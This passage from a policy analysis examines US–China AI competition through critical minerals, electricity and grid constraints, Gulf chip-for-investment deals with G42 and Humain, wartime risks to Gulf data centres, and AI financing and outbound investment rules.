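The US government has tried to make new production safe for investors. The Defense Department is now the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, and the United States signed an $8.5 billion minerals pact with Australia in October 2025 (Fortune's *America's manufacturing Achilles heel* (2026)). The department also guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. A company might need such a guarantee because the price of neodymium oxide has ranged from $39.50 to $193.75 a kilogram since 2020, and a plant that opens when prices are low can go bankrupt, according to IFP.

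In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a stockpile funded by a $10 billion government loan and nearly $2 billion of private money. Days later Vice-President JD Vance hosted ministers from more than 50 countries at the first Critical Minerals Ministerial and proposed a trading bloc with minimum prices, protected by tariffs. The IMF expects joint action to cost each importer less than building its own replacement for Chinese supply, because a refinery may need more customers than one country has.

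But a high price for refined metal hurts the manufacturers that use it. An American magnet maker that pays more for neodymium than its Chinese competitors may lose customers to them, which is why Rhodium Group warns that price floors could increase overall dependence on China. Chinese factories already make 94 per cent of the world's sintered neodymium magnets, the strongest kind, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. If the United States built refineries but no magnet factories, its manufacturers would still buy these magnets from China.

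Estimates of how long replacement will take range from two years to more than ten, partly because they describe different tasks. Bessent's two-year estimate is for breaking China's leverage. EconoFact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* estimates that building American processing capacity will take a decade or more. Akimitsu estimates four to five years to build a mine at a known deposit, and a decade or more from discovery to production.

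Bessent's goal is easier to reach because the United States would not have to replace all Chinese supply to weaken the threat. The first few refineries outside China would reduce its leverage most, according to the simple cost model used earlier. Two years still looks optimistic for heavy rare earths, because Mountain Pass cannot produce useful amounts of dysprosium or terbium.

In an Atlantic Council crisis exercise, participants facing a Chinese ban on neodymium, dysprosium and manganese concluded that the United States would need to turn quickly to stockpiles, emergency powers and allied suppliers, because new capacity would take years. Companies can also cut their use of rare earths. The US Energy Department, cited by Akimitsu, estimates that makers of some magnets would use about 43 per cent less heavy rare earth material if its price doubled. But magnets made without rare earths are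 only about a tenth as strong as those made with them, and recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of old magnets.

Gallium should be quicker to replace because Western alumina refineries need only extra recovery equipment, not a new mine. An assessment cited by Akimitsu found that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the gallium the world now produces. Refinery owners have had little reason to install the equipment while China sells the metal cheaply, and each extension of the truce makes the investment harder to justify.

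## Electricity in the United States and China

The United States and China do not buy electricity from each other, so China cannot withhold it from American companies as it can gallium and rare earths. China's abundant electricity mainly helps it at home, by letting it run as many AI chips as it can get. A government that wants leverage from energy is more likely to get it from the equipment that new power supplies need, especially gas turbines, large transformers and batteries.

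### The size of the gap

China generated about 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Its generation rose by almost 500 TWh that year, about as much as Germany generates in a year (Ritchie, 2026, *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year*). American generation rose by 423 TWh over the five years to 2025, according to Akimitsu's figures.

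China also builds power stations much faster. It added 543 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2025, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, roughly ten times as much as the United States. Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) puts the total at 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 per cent in a year, which works out at about 410 GW. But yearly generation is a fairer comparison, because capacity is only the most that a power station can produce at one moment, and nearly half of China's is wind and solar, which often produce much less. The average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026).

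Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the best-known estimate of American data-centre demand in December 2024. It estimated that data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*. In the laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect the share to be 11.8 per cent by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

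*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a state-media article, gives China's current electricity use. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast for China by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The figures for growth in total demand come from the International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

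| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 4,430 TWh | 10,600 TWh |
| Expected growth in total demand, 2025 to 2030 | over 420 TWh | about 2,600 TWh |
| Recent data-centre use | 192 TWh in 2024 (4.7 per cent of the total) | about 170 TWh in 2025 (1.6 per cent) |
| Forecast data-centre use in 2030 | 649 TWh (11.8 per cent) | 774 TWh (6 per cent) |

By 2030, data centres in the United States and China could use similar amounts of electricity, but they would put about twice as much strain on the American system. Forecasts for the United States conflict, however. Smith and colleagues expect data centres alone to add 457 TWh of demand between 2024 and 2030, more than the IEA expects the whole country to add in five years. One reason is that Smith and colleagues calculate demand from expected server deliveries without considering whether the grid could supply it. Forecasts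 also change quickly. BloombergNEF raised its estimate of American data-centre demand in 2035 by 83 per cent in seven months (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*).

### What a gigawatt costs, and what a delay costs

Electricity costs industry more on average in China than in the United States. In 2024 energy-intensive industries paid 6.3 cents a kilowatt-hour in the United States, 7.7 in China and 11.5 in the European Union, according to IEA figures reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The order was the same in 2025, when European prices were about double American ones and more than 50 per cent above Chinese ones, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. A Chinese company can pay less than the average by building beside wind and solar farms in Inner Mongolia, but American companies can also look for cheap sites.

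Suppose the difference were much larger, and an American data centre paid 8 cents while a Chinese one paid 4. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

This costs about $700 million at 8 cents and $350 million at 4 cents, so the cheaper site saves $350 million a year.

The servers cost far more than that. The earlier smuggling estimate used a price of $400,000 and a power draw of 14 kilowatts for each eight-chip server. At those figures, one gigawatt would run about 71,000 servers costing $29 billion. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years, so the yearly cost is about $5.7 billion. This rough figure could be too high, because some buyers pay less for each server and cooling takes part of the gigawatt, or too low, because it leaves out the building and the network.

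Halving the price of electricity would save about 6 per cent of that yearly cost. If the servers were ready before the grid connection, each month of waiting would waste about $475 million worth of their working life, which is more than the cheaper electricity would save in a year. A company can avoid this waste by ordering its servers later, but it still loses a month of revenue or research. An early connection is therefore worth much more to the company than a low electricity price.

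### The American queue

Grid connections are slow in the United States. Akimitsu's widely quoted figure of about five years for a typical wait comes from a 2024 source and describes new power stations, not data centres. Li reports a more recent Wood Mackenzie estimate that grid operators would serve only about 28 per cent of the more than 1,000 GW that data-centre developers had requested. The real shortfall is smaller than this suggests, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to need about 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, while 28 per cent of 1,000 GW is 280 GW, nearly twice as much.

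The amount developers will pay to avoid the queue is better evidence of a shortage. Many now plan to generate their own electricity from gas, and according to Li, Amazon has been developing a Texas site with a 7.65 GW gas plant. A plant that cannot rely on the grid needs spare generators, so developers must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than they use, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to need another 17 GW of connections every year, so on-site gas would cover little more than a year's growth.

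Companies can install computing equipment much faster than utilities can obtain permits and build substations, which *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes as the underlying problem. Money alone therefore does not determine where AI can expand. Yew and Wen, citing IEA figures, report that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies and that waits for important grid components have doubled in three years. Local opposition also blocked or delayed American projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

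China has less of this problem because the state plans its grid and its data centres together. By July 2026 it had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over long distances from the windy and sunny north and west. A programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" sends computing work such as AI training to the regions where the power is generated. Figures from Xinhua and Yicai suggest that China also has spare generating capacity, although weather and the growing share of solar partly explain why its power plants run for few hours.

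### How far cheap power can replace good chips

The electricity cost of an AI task is the electricity it uses multiplied by the price. A chip that uses twice as much electricity for the same work costs the same to power at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour as the more efficient chip does at 8 cents. This matters to China because its own chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same task.

In late 2025, local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly began cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. The subsidy compensated AI companies for the disadvantage of relying on Chinese chips, which they did partly because Beijing had discouraged them from buying Nvidia's. It also gave Huawei and other domestic chipmakers more customers.

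Such subsidies can offset only a small increase in server costs. In the one-gigawatt example, electricity at 8 cents makes up only about 11 per cent of the combined cost of servers and power, so even free electricity would compensate a company only if its servers cost no more than about 12 per cent extra for the same work. AI Futures Project thinks American controls add 60 per cent to Chinese compute costs, and cheap power can cover only a small part of that. It also does not help a company that cannot get enough chips at any price.

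### Turbines, transformers and batteries

Foreign fuel suppliers have little leverage over power stations in the United States and China, though both countries are more exposed through equipment. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas supply. Wholesale electricity prices rose by more than 30 per cent in the European Union and Japan but hardly changed in the United States, which has its own gas, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. China relies mostly on its own coal, hydropower, wind and solar power.

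Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and buyers reportedly faced waits of up to seven years for some models. These delays are a serious problem for American developers, but they don't give a rival country leverage over the United States, because the suppliers are American or allied. The suppliers' governments could block turbine sales to China, but this would achieve little, because China gets only about 3 per cent of its electricity from gas and could burn more coal instead.

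Western governments have withheld turbines before. The European Union banned their supply to Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014, but in 2017 turbines that Siemens had sold for a plant in southern Russia were found in Crimea. The ban delayed Crimea's new power stations but did not prevent them.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or supply a data centre, are a more obvious American weakness. Manufacturers build each one to order, and American buyers waited about two and a half years on average in 2025. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the United States depends heavily on imports, including some from China. But it also buys from South Korea, Mexico and Europe, so China alone could delay deliveries but not stop them. No government is known to have withheld transformers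 to win a concession over AI. The United States has, however, restricted its own purchases. In December 2020 it ordered utilities that supplied important military sites not to buy certain Chinese grid equipment, for fear of sabotage. It withdrew the order the following year.

Batteries come closest to giving China leverage. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and batteries smooth those swings. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and processes nearly all the graphite that goes into them. Its factories have plenty of capacity, so buyers avoid the long waits they face for turbines. But buyers would struggle to replace Chinese supplies quickly.

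China has already threatened to restrict battery exports. On 9 October 2025, alongside its wider rare-earth rules, it announced licence requirements for high-performance lithium batteries and for the materials and machines used to make batteries. It suspended them under the Busan truce. The rule on finished batteries covered only those that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, so it would have exempted most batteries for data centres and grids. Korean companies also make storage batteries in the United States, although they still need Chinese materials.

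Cutting off all battery exports would cost China much more than withholding rare earths. China earned more than $60 billion from lithium-ion battery exports in 2024, over 17 times what it earned from rare earths and magnets. Batteries therefore meet Fishman's condition of unequal harm less clearly than rare earths do.

### Will China's power supply decide the AI race?

Several American technology leaders think electricity might give China an advantage in AI. OpenAI warned that the United States could not keep its lead if an "electron gap" with China persisted. Elon Musk has called electricity the main constraint on AI and predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. Both would benefit from faster permits for power stations, but the delays they complain about are real.

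Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so developers will compete on price, and that electricity output and cost will determine that price. In the one-gigawatt example, servers cost about eight times as much as power, which counts against this argument for new data centres. The argument works better for chips that a company has already paid for, because the company can profitably run them for any customer who covers the electricity and other running costs. Cheap power then lets it charge less.

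The main objection is that China already has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. At 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, all the compute that IFP forecast for China in 2027 would need about 11 GW:

8.8 million × 1.25 kilowatts = 11 GW

It would use about 96 TWh if it ran all year. This is less than 1 per cent of the electricity China generated in 2025, and a fifth of what it added that year. Less efficient Chinese chips might double or triple the figure, and cooling would add more, but the forecast also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which don't use China's electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* says China has the advantage in energy and the United States leads in capital and frontier models. It adds that a country leading in AI development may still lose economically if others control inputs it needs.

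AI needs both chips and electricity, so each country gains most from more of whichever it is short of. Another gigawatt is worth more in the United States, where companies have chips they don't yet have the power to run, and another million accelerators would be worth more in China.

China's electricity would matter most if its chip production grew quickly, as it does in the worse of Rhodium Group's two 2030 outcomes for the United States. Chinese companies could then connect new chips almost as fast as factories delivered them, while American companies might still be waiting for substations. The United States has several years to shorten that wait, and its companies can build data centres in countries with spare power, including the Gulf states. If Chinese chipmakers still depend on memory and machines they cannot import, much of the extra electricity will go to factories, cars and air conditioners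 instead.

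## Gulf states trading energy and capital for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plentiful energy, empty land and some of the world's largest state investment funds, but they make neither advanced chips nor leading AI models. American AI companies, meanwhile, wait years for grid connections. Since 2025 both countries have offered power, money and limits on Chinese technology in return for American chips. Washington can set terms because Gulf buyers have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips since 2023.

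### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

The UAE made its main concession on China before it had any formal AI agreement with Washington. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the country's leading AI company, G42. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and American officials feared it might pass technology to China.

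In December 2023, two months after the United States extended its licence requirement to the Gulf, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 sold its Chinese shares soon afterwards. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and took a seat on its board. Cutting AI ties with China later became part of the UAE's deal with the US government, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

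The UAE had a poor alternative to US chips, since Huawei could not make enough accelerators even for Chinese customers. It gave up less in software, where it had more choice. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba.

### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced the main deal in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE had already promised in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its GDP. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to American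 ones.

The same package included a project by the American defence company RTX and Emirates Global Aluminium to produce gallium. The project was small beside the aircraft orders and oil deals, but it could help the United States if China's export controls cause a gallium shortage.

In return, the UAE got American support for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would help operate it, and nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it. The agreement reserves the computing capacity for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud providers. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the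 UAE's current demand.

### Licences in instalments

The US and the UAE planned for the sale of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year to the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). But Washington did not license them all at once. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* describes months of negotiation, during which Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained that the chips were being held up until the UAE settled its investment commitments.

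The first licences, issued in October 2025, excluded G42 and covered only chips that American companies would run in their own UAE data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Officials told reporters that later licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investments progressed. The UAE had not yet broken its $1.4 trillion down into specific projects, so Washington had good reason to withhold some licences.

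G42's turn came in November. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 expected. Each GB300 needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the licence would fill about 70 megawatts:

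35,000 × 2 kilowatts = 70 megawatts

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent. Later buyers can expect to make offers similar to those of the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### Who owns and runs Stargate UAE

The campus begins with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI (G42, 2025). Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, is constructing the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* concludes that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, the UAE would own expensive chips that it could not freely rent out.

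The UAE also wants some of the capacity for itself. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. There is already domestic demand for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft study that puts the UAE among the countries where the largest share of people use it.

In December 2025 the chief executive of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala promised that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that Khazna had finished the two buildings for it. But the site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test power and cooling before customers can use the computers, according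 to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, more than a year late, was also close to delivery. Microsoft and G42 had planned to add another 200 megawatts at their existing data centres by late 2026, according to The Circuit's *Microsoft, G42 to expand capacity of joint data centers in UAE* (2025).

Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. That date now looks early, because Epoch AI assumed that builders would start eight more buildings from about December 2025, but Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026. If those buildings take 18 months, like the first two, the full gigawatt will be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. G42 is still discussing the other four gigawatts with American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's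 *From Oil to AI*.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path through Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025. The kingdom promised $600 billion of investment and trade that month. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion in Washington in November, the day before the Commerce Department announced Humain's licence. Humain has also reportedly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

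Humain has spread its orders among more suppliers than G42 has. Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Dealing with several chipmakers protects Humain from a shortage at any one of them, but it still depends on Washington, which licenses all of their chip exports to the company.

Saudi Arabia's Humain had chips running before Stargate UAE. AMD accelerators were serving customers in Saudi Arabia by September 2026, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 megawatts more from 2027. In October, Humain ordered up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips, for delivery from late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts,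 according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Amsterdam cloud company Nebius became the first customer for a much larger Humain campus at Neom, on the Red Sea (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI company | G42 | Humain |
| Investment promised to the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later almost $1 trillion |
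| Company's licence of November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| Planned capacity | 5 gigawatts at one campus | over 6 gigawatts |
| Known customers | OpenAI, with other American companies in talks | Nebius and an unnamed American company, among others |
| Position in late 2026 | first 200 megawatts at the campus built, not yet running | AMD systems running, 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems on order |

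Humain's known financing falls far short of what six gigawatts would require. In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog, breaks this down into $373 million for grid connections that could serve one gigawatt and $293 million for chips that would use 25 megawatts. At Epoch AI's cost for Stargate UAE, about $38 million a megawatt, 25 megawatts would cost about $950 million including buildings, so Humain needs other funding even for that capacity. According to the blog, the larger grid loan is a bet that connections will become scarcer than chips. Saudi Arabia may also have put more into the grid because it can build substations without US approval.

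### State funds as investors

Gulf governments also invest directly in American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, was one of the first backers of Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. ADQ, another Abu Dhabi fund he chaired at the time, joined a $25 billion venture to invest in American energy and data centres, according to a March 2025 report in the Inquirer. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026.

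Small shareholders cannot tell an AI company what to do, but the company may be reluctant to upset them if it hopes for more of their money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point to staff in a July 2025 memo that Wired published. He expected Gulf investment to enrich dictators and feared that the promise of future funding would give them some influence. But he thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their money.

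### What the Iran war did to the plan

Gulf states presented themselves as a safe place to build data centres until February 2026, when American and Israeli air strikes on Iran started a war. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that hosted American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

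That March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional sites of 18 American technology companies, including Oracle and Microsoft, to be legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April the Iranian armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

The UAE is now redesigning the campus. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the first gigawatt would go ahead with extra protection, but that the rest would probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering missile interceptors, underground halls and, for military data, sites inside mountains. Spreading the buildings limits what one attack can destroy, but makes the campus less suitable for training the largest models.

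Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened the money behind these projects more than their electricity. Fishman describes how Iran struck a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, after which tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stayed away while Iran's own sailed through. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that bypass the strait, but these cannot carry all their usual exports. Lower oil exports and higher defence spending leave less for foreign investment, although higher oil prices partly offset the loss. The UAE's power stations can keep running because they use nuclear fuel, sunlight and gas that does not come through the strait by ship.

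The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that construction had continued in both countries and that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away". The Nvidia and Nebius deals of October support that claim. The state loans to Humain are weaker evidence, because a government fund may lend where a private bank would not.

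Insurance could change the economics more than any single attack. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover or bear the risk. Suppose war cover for a one-gigawatt data centre cost 1 per cent of its value each year:

1 per cent of $37.9 billion = $379 million

This figure is illustrative, not a quoted premium, but it exceeds the $350 million a year saved by halving the price of electricity in the earlier one-gigawatt example. A small annual risk of losing the site can therefore offset the savings from cheap Gulf power. The case for building there now depends more on how quickly the hosts can supply land, power and money.

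### Who can pressure whom after the chips arrive

Washington cannot easily take back the chips already running in Abu Dhabi, just as it cannot easily take back those already sold to China. But it can refuse to license the next generation and order American companies to stop providing software, repairs and staff. That threat is powerful while so little of the campus exists. The first 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the planned five gigawatts, so the Emirati government would put the rest at risk if it broke the rules.

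The Gulf states can delay investments, refuse to expand the power supply or demand better terms for the next site. So far American companies have had little to fear from this, because they could build elsewhere. The power capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus would equal only about 3 per cent of the grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to need in 2030. Neither Gulf energy nor Gulf capital meets Fishman's definition of a chokepoint.

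The UAE's bargaining position should improve as it builds data centers. If OpenAI comes to rely on a gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, it could not replace that capacity for a year or more, and the government could threaten to interrupt it. If the government carried out the threat, the UAE would lose its chip supply and its reputation with every other customer. The threat would be more useful for winning a better price, or more capacity for Emirati users, than for changing American foreign policy.

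Washington also benefits from the order in which the two sides delivered, because G42 gave up its relationship with Huawei about two years before it received its own chip licence, and rebuilding that relationship would be slow. The UAE can still spread its investments over ten years and slow them if licences stop. Each government therefore has something to withhold at every stage, which may explain why the deal has survived the delays.

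The war has tied the chips more closely to defence. The UAE needs American interceptors to protect data centres that Iran threatens because of their American connections. Washington can therefore threaten to withhold both chips and interceptors, a joint threat of the kind that Clayton and colleagues describe. The United States also has a stronger reason to defend the UAE, since a successful attack could now destroy computing capacity that an American AI company needs.

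### Diversion, offshoring and autocratic hosts

Critics fear that China will get the chips or the use of them. The UAE's ambassador in Washington responds in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, which describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that inspectors could simply count the machines. His argument is persuasive for physical smuggling. A GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne and holds 72 chips, so G42's whole licence covers fewer than 500 racks.

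Counting racks does not show who uses them. A Chinese company could rent capacity through a front company, and someone with access to the building might steal a model's parameters. American operators can check their customers, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies in the Gulf too. The risk is greater for chips that G42 or Humain runs itself, which is probably why Washington licensed American operators first.

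Another objection is that the United States would be moving an important resource abroad. Critics quoted by The National (2025) called it "a major unforced error" to put so many chips in a second conflict-prone region, after Taiwan. The article presents the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge as an answer, but spending in America does not protect chips in Abu Dhabi. Seven months later, the war showed that the critics were right about the danger.

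Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at one gigawatt, more than two-fifths of the 4.6 million that IFP estimated for all of China in 2026. Five such clusters would exceed IFP's forecast for China in 2027. Whether exporting these chips weakens the United States depends on whether its companies are shorter of chips or of power. The power shortage described earlier suggests that, at least for the modest number of chips licensed so far, the Gulf adds capacity that would otherwise come later. The UAE has also promised to match that capacity in the United States, which would add more.

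The hosts' political systems create a problem that audits cannot fully solve. Sheikh Tahnoun oversees national security, controls G42 and chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. If an American operator refused a request for surveillance or for access to a customer's data, it could not appeal to an independent Emirati regulator. Supporters of the deals reply that Gulf governments would turn to China if Washington refused them chips. That argument was weak in 2025, when Huawei had few chips to export, but it will become stronger if Chinese production grows. Washington can therefore impose conditions more easily now than it will be able to when the later phases of the campus need licences.

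## Finance: funding, screening and investment pledges

Most of the money behind American AI comes from the profits of American technology companies and from the investors who buy their shares and bonds. Gulf investors supply only a small part. Washington can keep American investors out of Chinese AI companies and shut foreign companies out of the dollar payment system. Since 2025 it has also used tariffs to make Japan and South Korea promise investment. But heavy borrowing for AI also has a downside for the United States, and investors began to worry about it when AI shares fell in autumn 2026.

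### Who can pay for AI

Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford University figures that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* gives $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China in 2025, so American investment grew from about 12 times China's to about 23 times in a year.

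These figures leave out most of what large companies spend from their own revenue. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and their equipment. The figures also understate China's spending, because the state pays for much of it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the Chinese government spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. That averages $90 billion a year across the three fields, about a seventh of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

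American capital markets let a company build more than it could pay for out of its own profits. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is an example. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80 per cent stake. The venture raised about $27 billion, mostly by selling bonds to large investors, and leases the site to Meta. Meta can leave after four years, but it has guaranteed the investors a minimum value for the buildings if it does. The investors can resell their bonds, and Meta has the use of the data centre without carrying all the debt itself.

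China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), can support a chipmaker through years of losses that would drive private investors away. State funding like this suits a country trying to copy a known technology. It is less suited to backing ten unproven AI developers in the hope that one succeeds, because an official who loses public money may have to answer for it. Private money is scarcer. When the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, each raised well under $1 billion.

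Europe has plenty of savings but invests little of them in young companies. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU households saved €1.39 trillion in 2022, against €840 billion in the United States. Much of the EU money is in bank deposits, and differing national rules on tax and insolvency make it hard for investment funds to grow across borders. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about three-quarters of it from ASML. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank pledged $110 billion to OpenAI.

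All this money gives the United States an advantage, but only limited leverage. American companies can order memory chips and gas turbines years ahead, which leaves poorer buyers waiting. But the US government can't demand anything in return for a place in the queue, because the orders belong to the companies.

### Limits on American investment in China

The American rule on outbound investment took effect in January 2025, under an executive order that President Biden had signed in August 2023. It bars American investors from financing Chinese AI systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also bars them from financing any Chinese model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or 10²⁴ if the model learns mainly from biological sequences. Ten thousand H100s running at about 40 per cent of their top speed would reach the higher limit in a month:

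10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ a second) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Investors may still finance smaller models, but they have to notify the Treasury if training takes more than 10²³ calculations. They may also buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, so an American pension fund can own part of Alibaba. The rules mainly target the help that comes with venture capital, such as management advice and introductions to customers and engineers.

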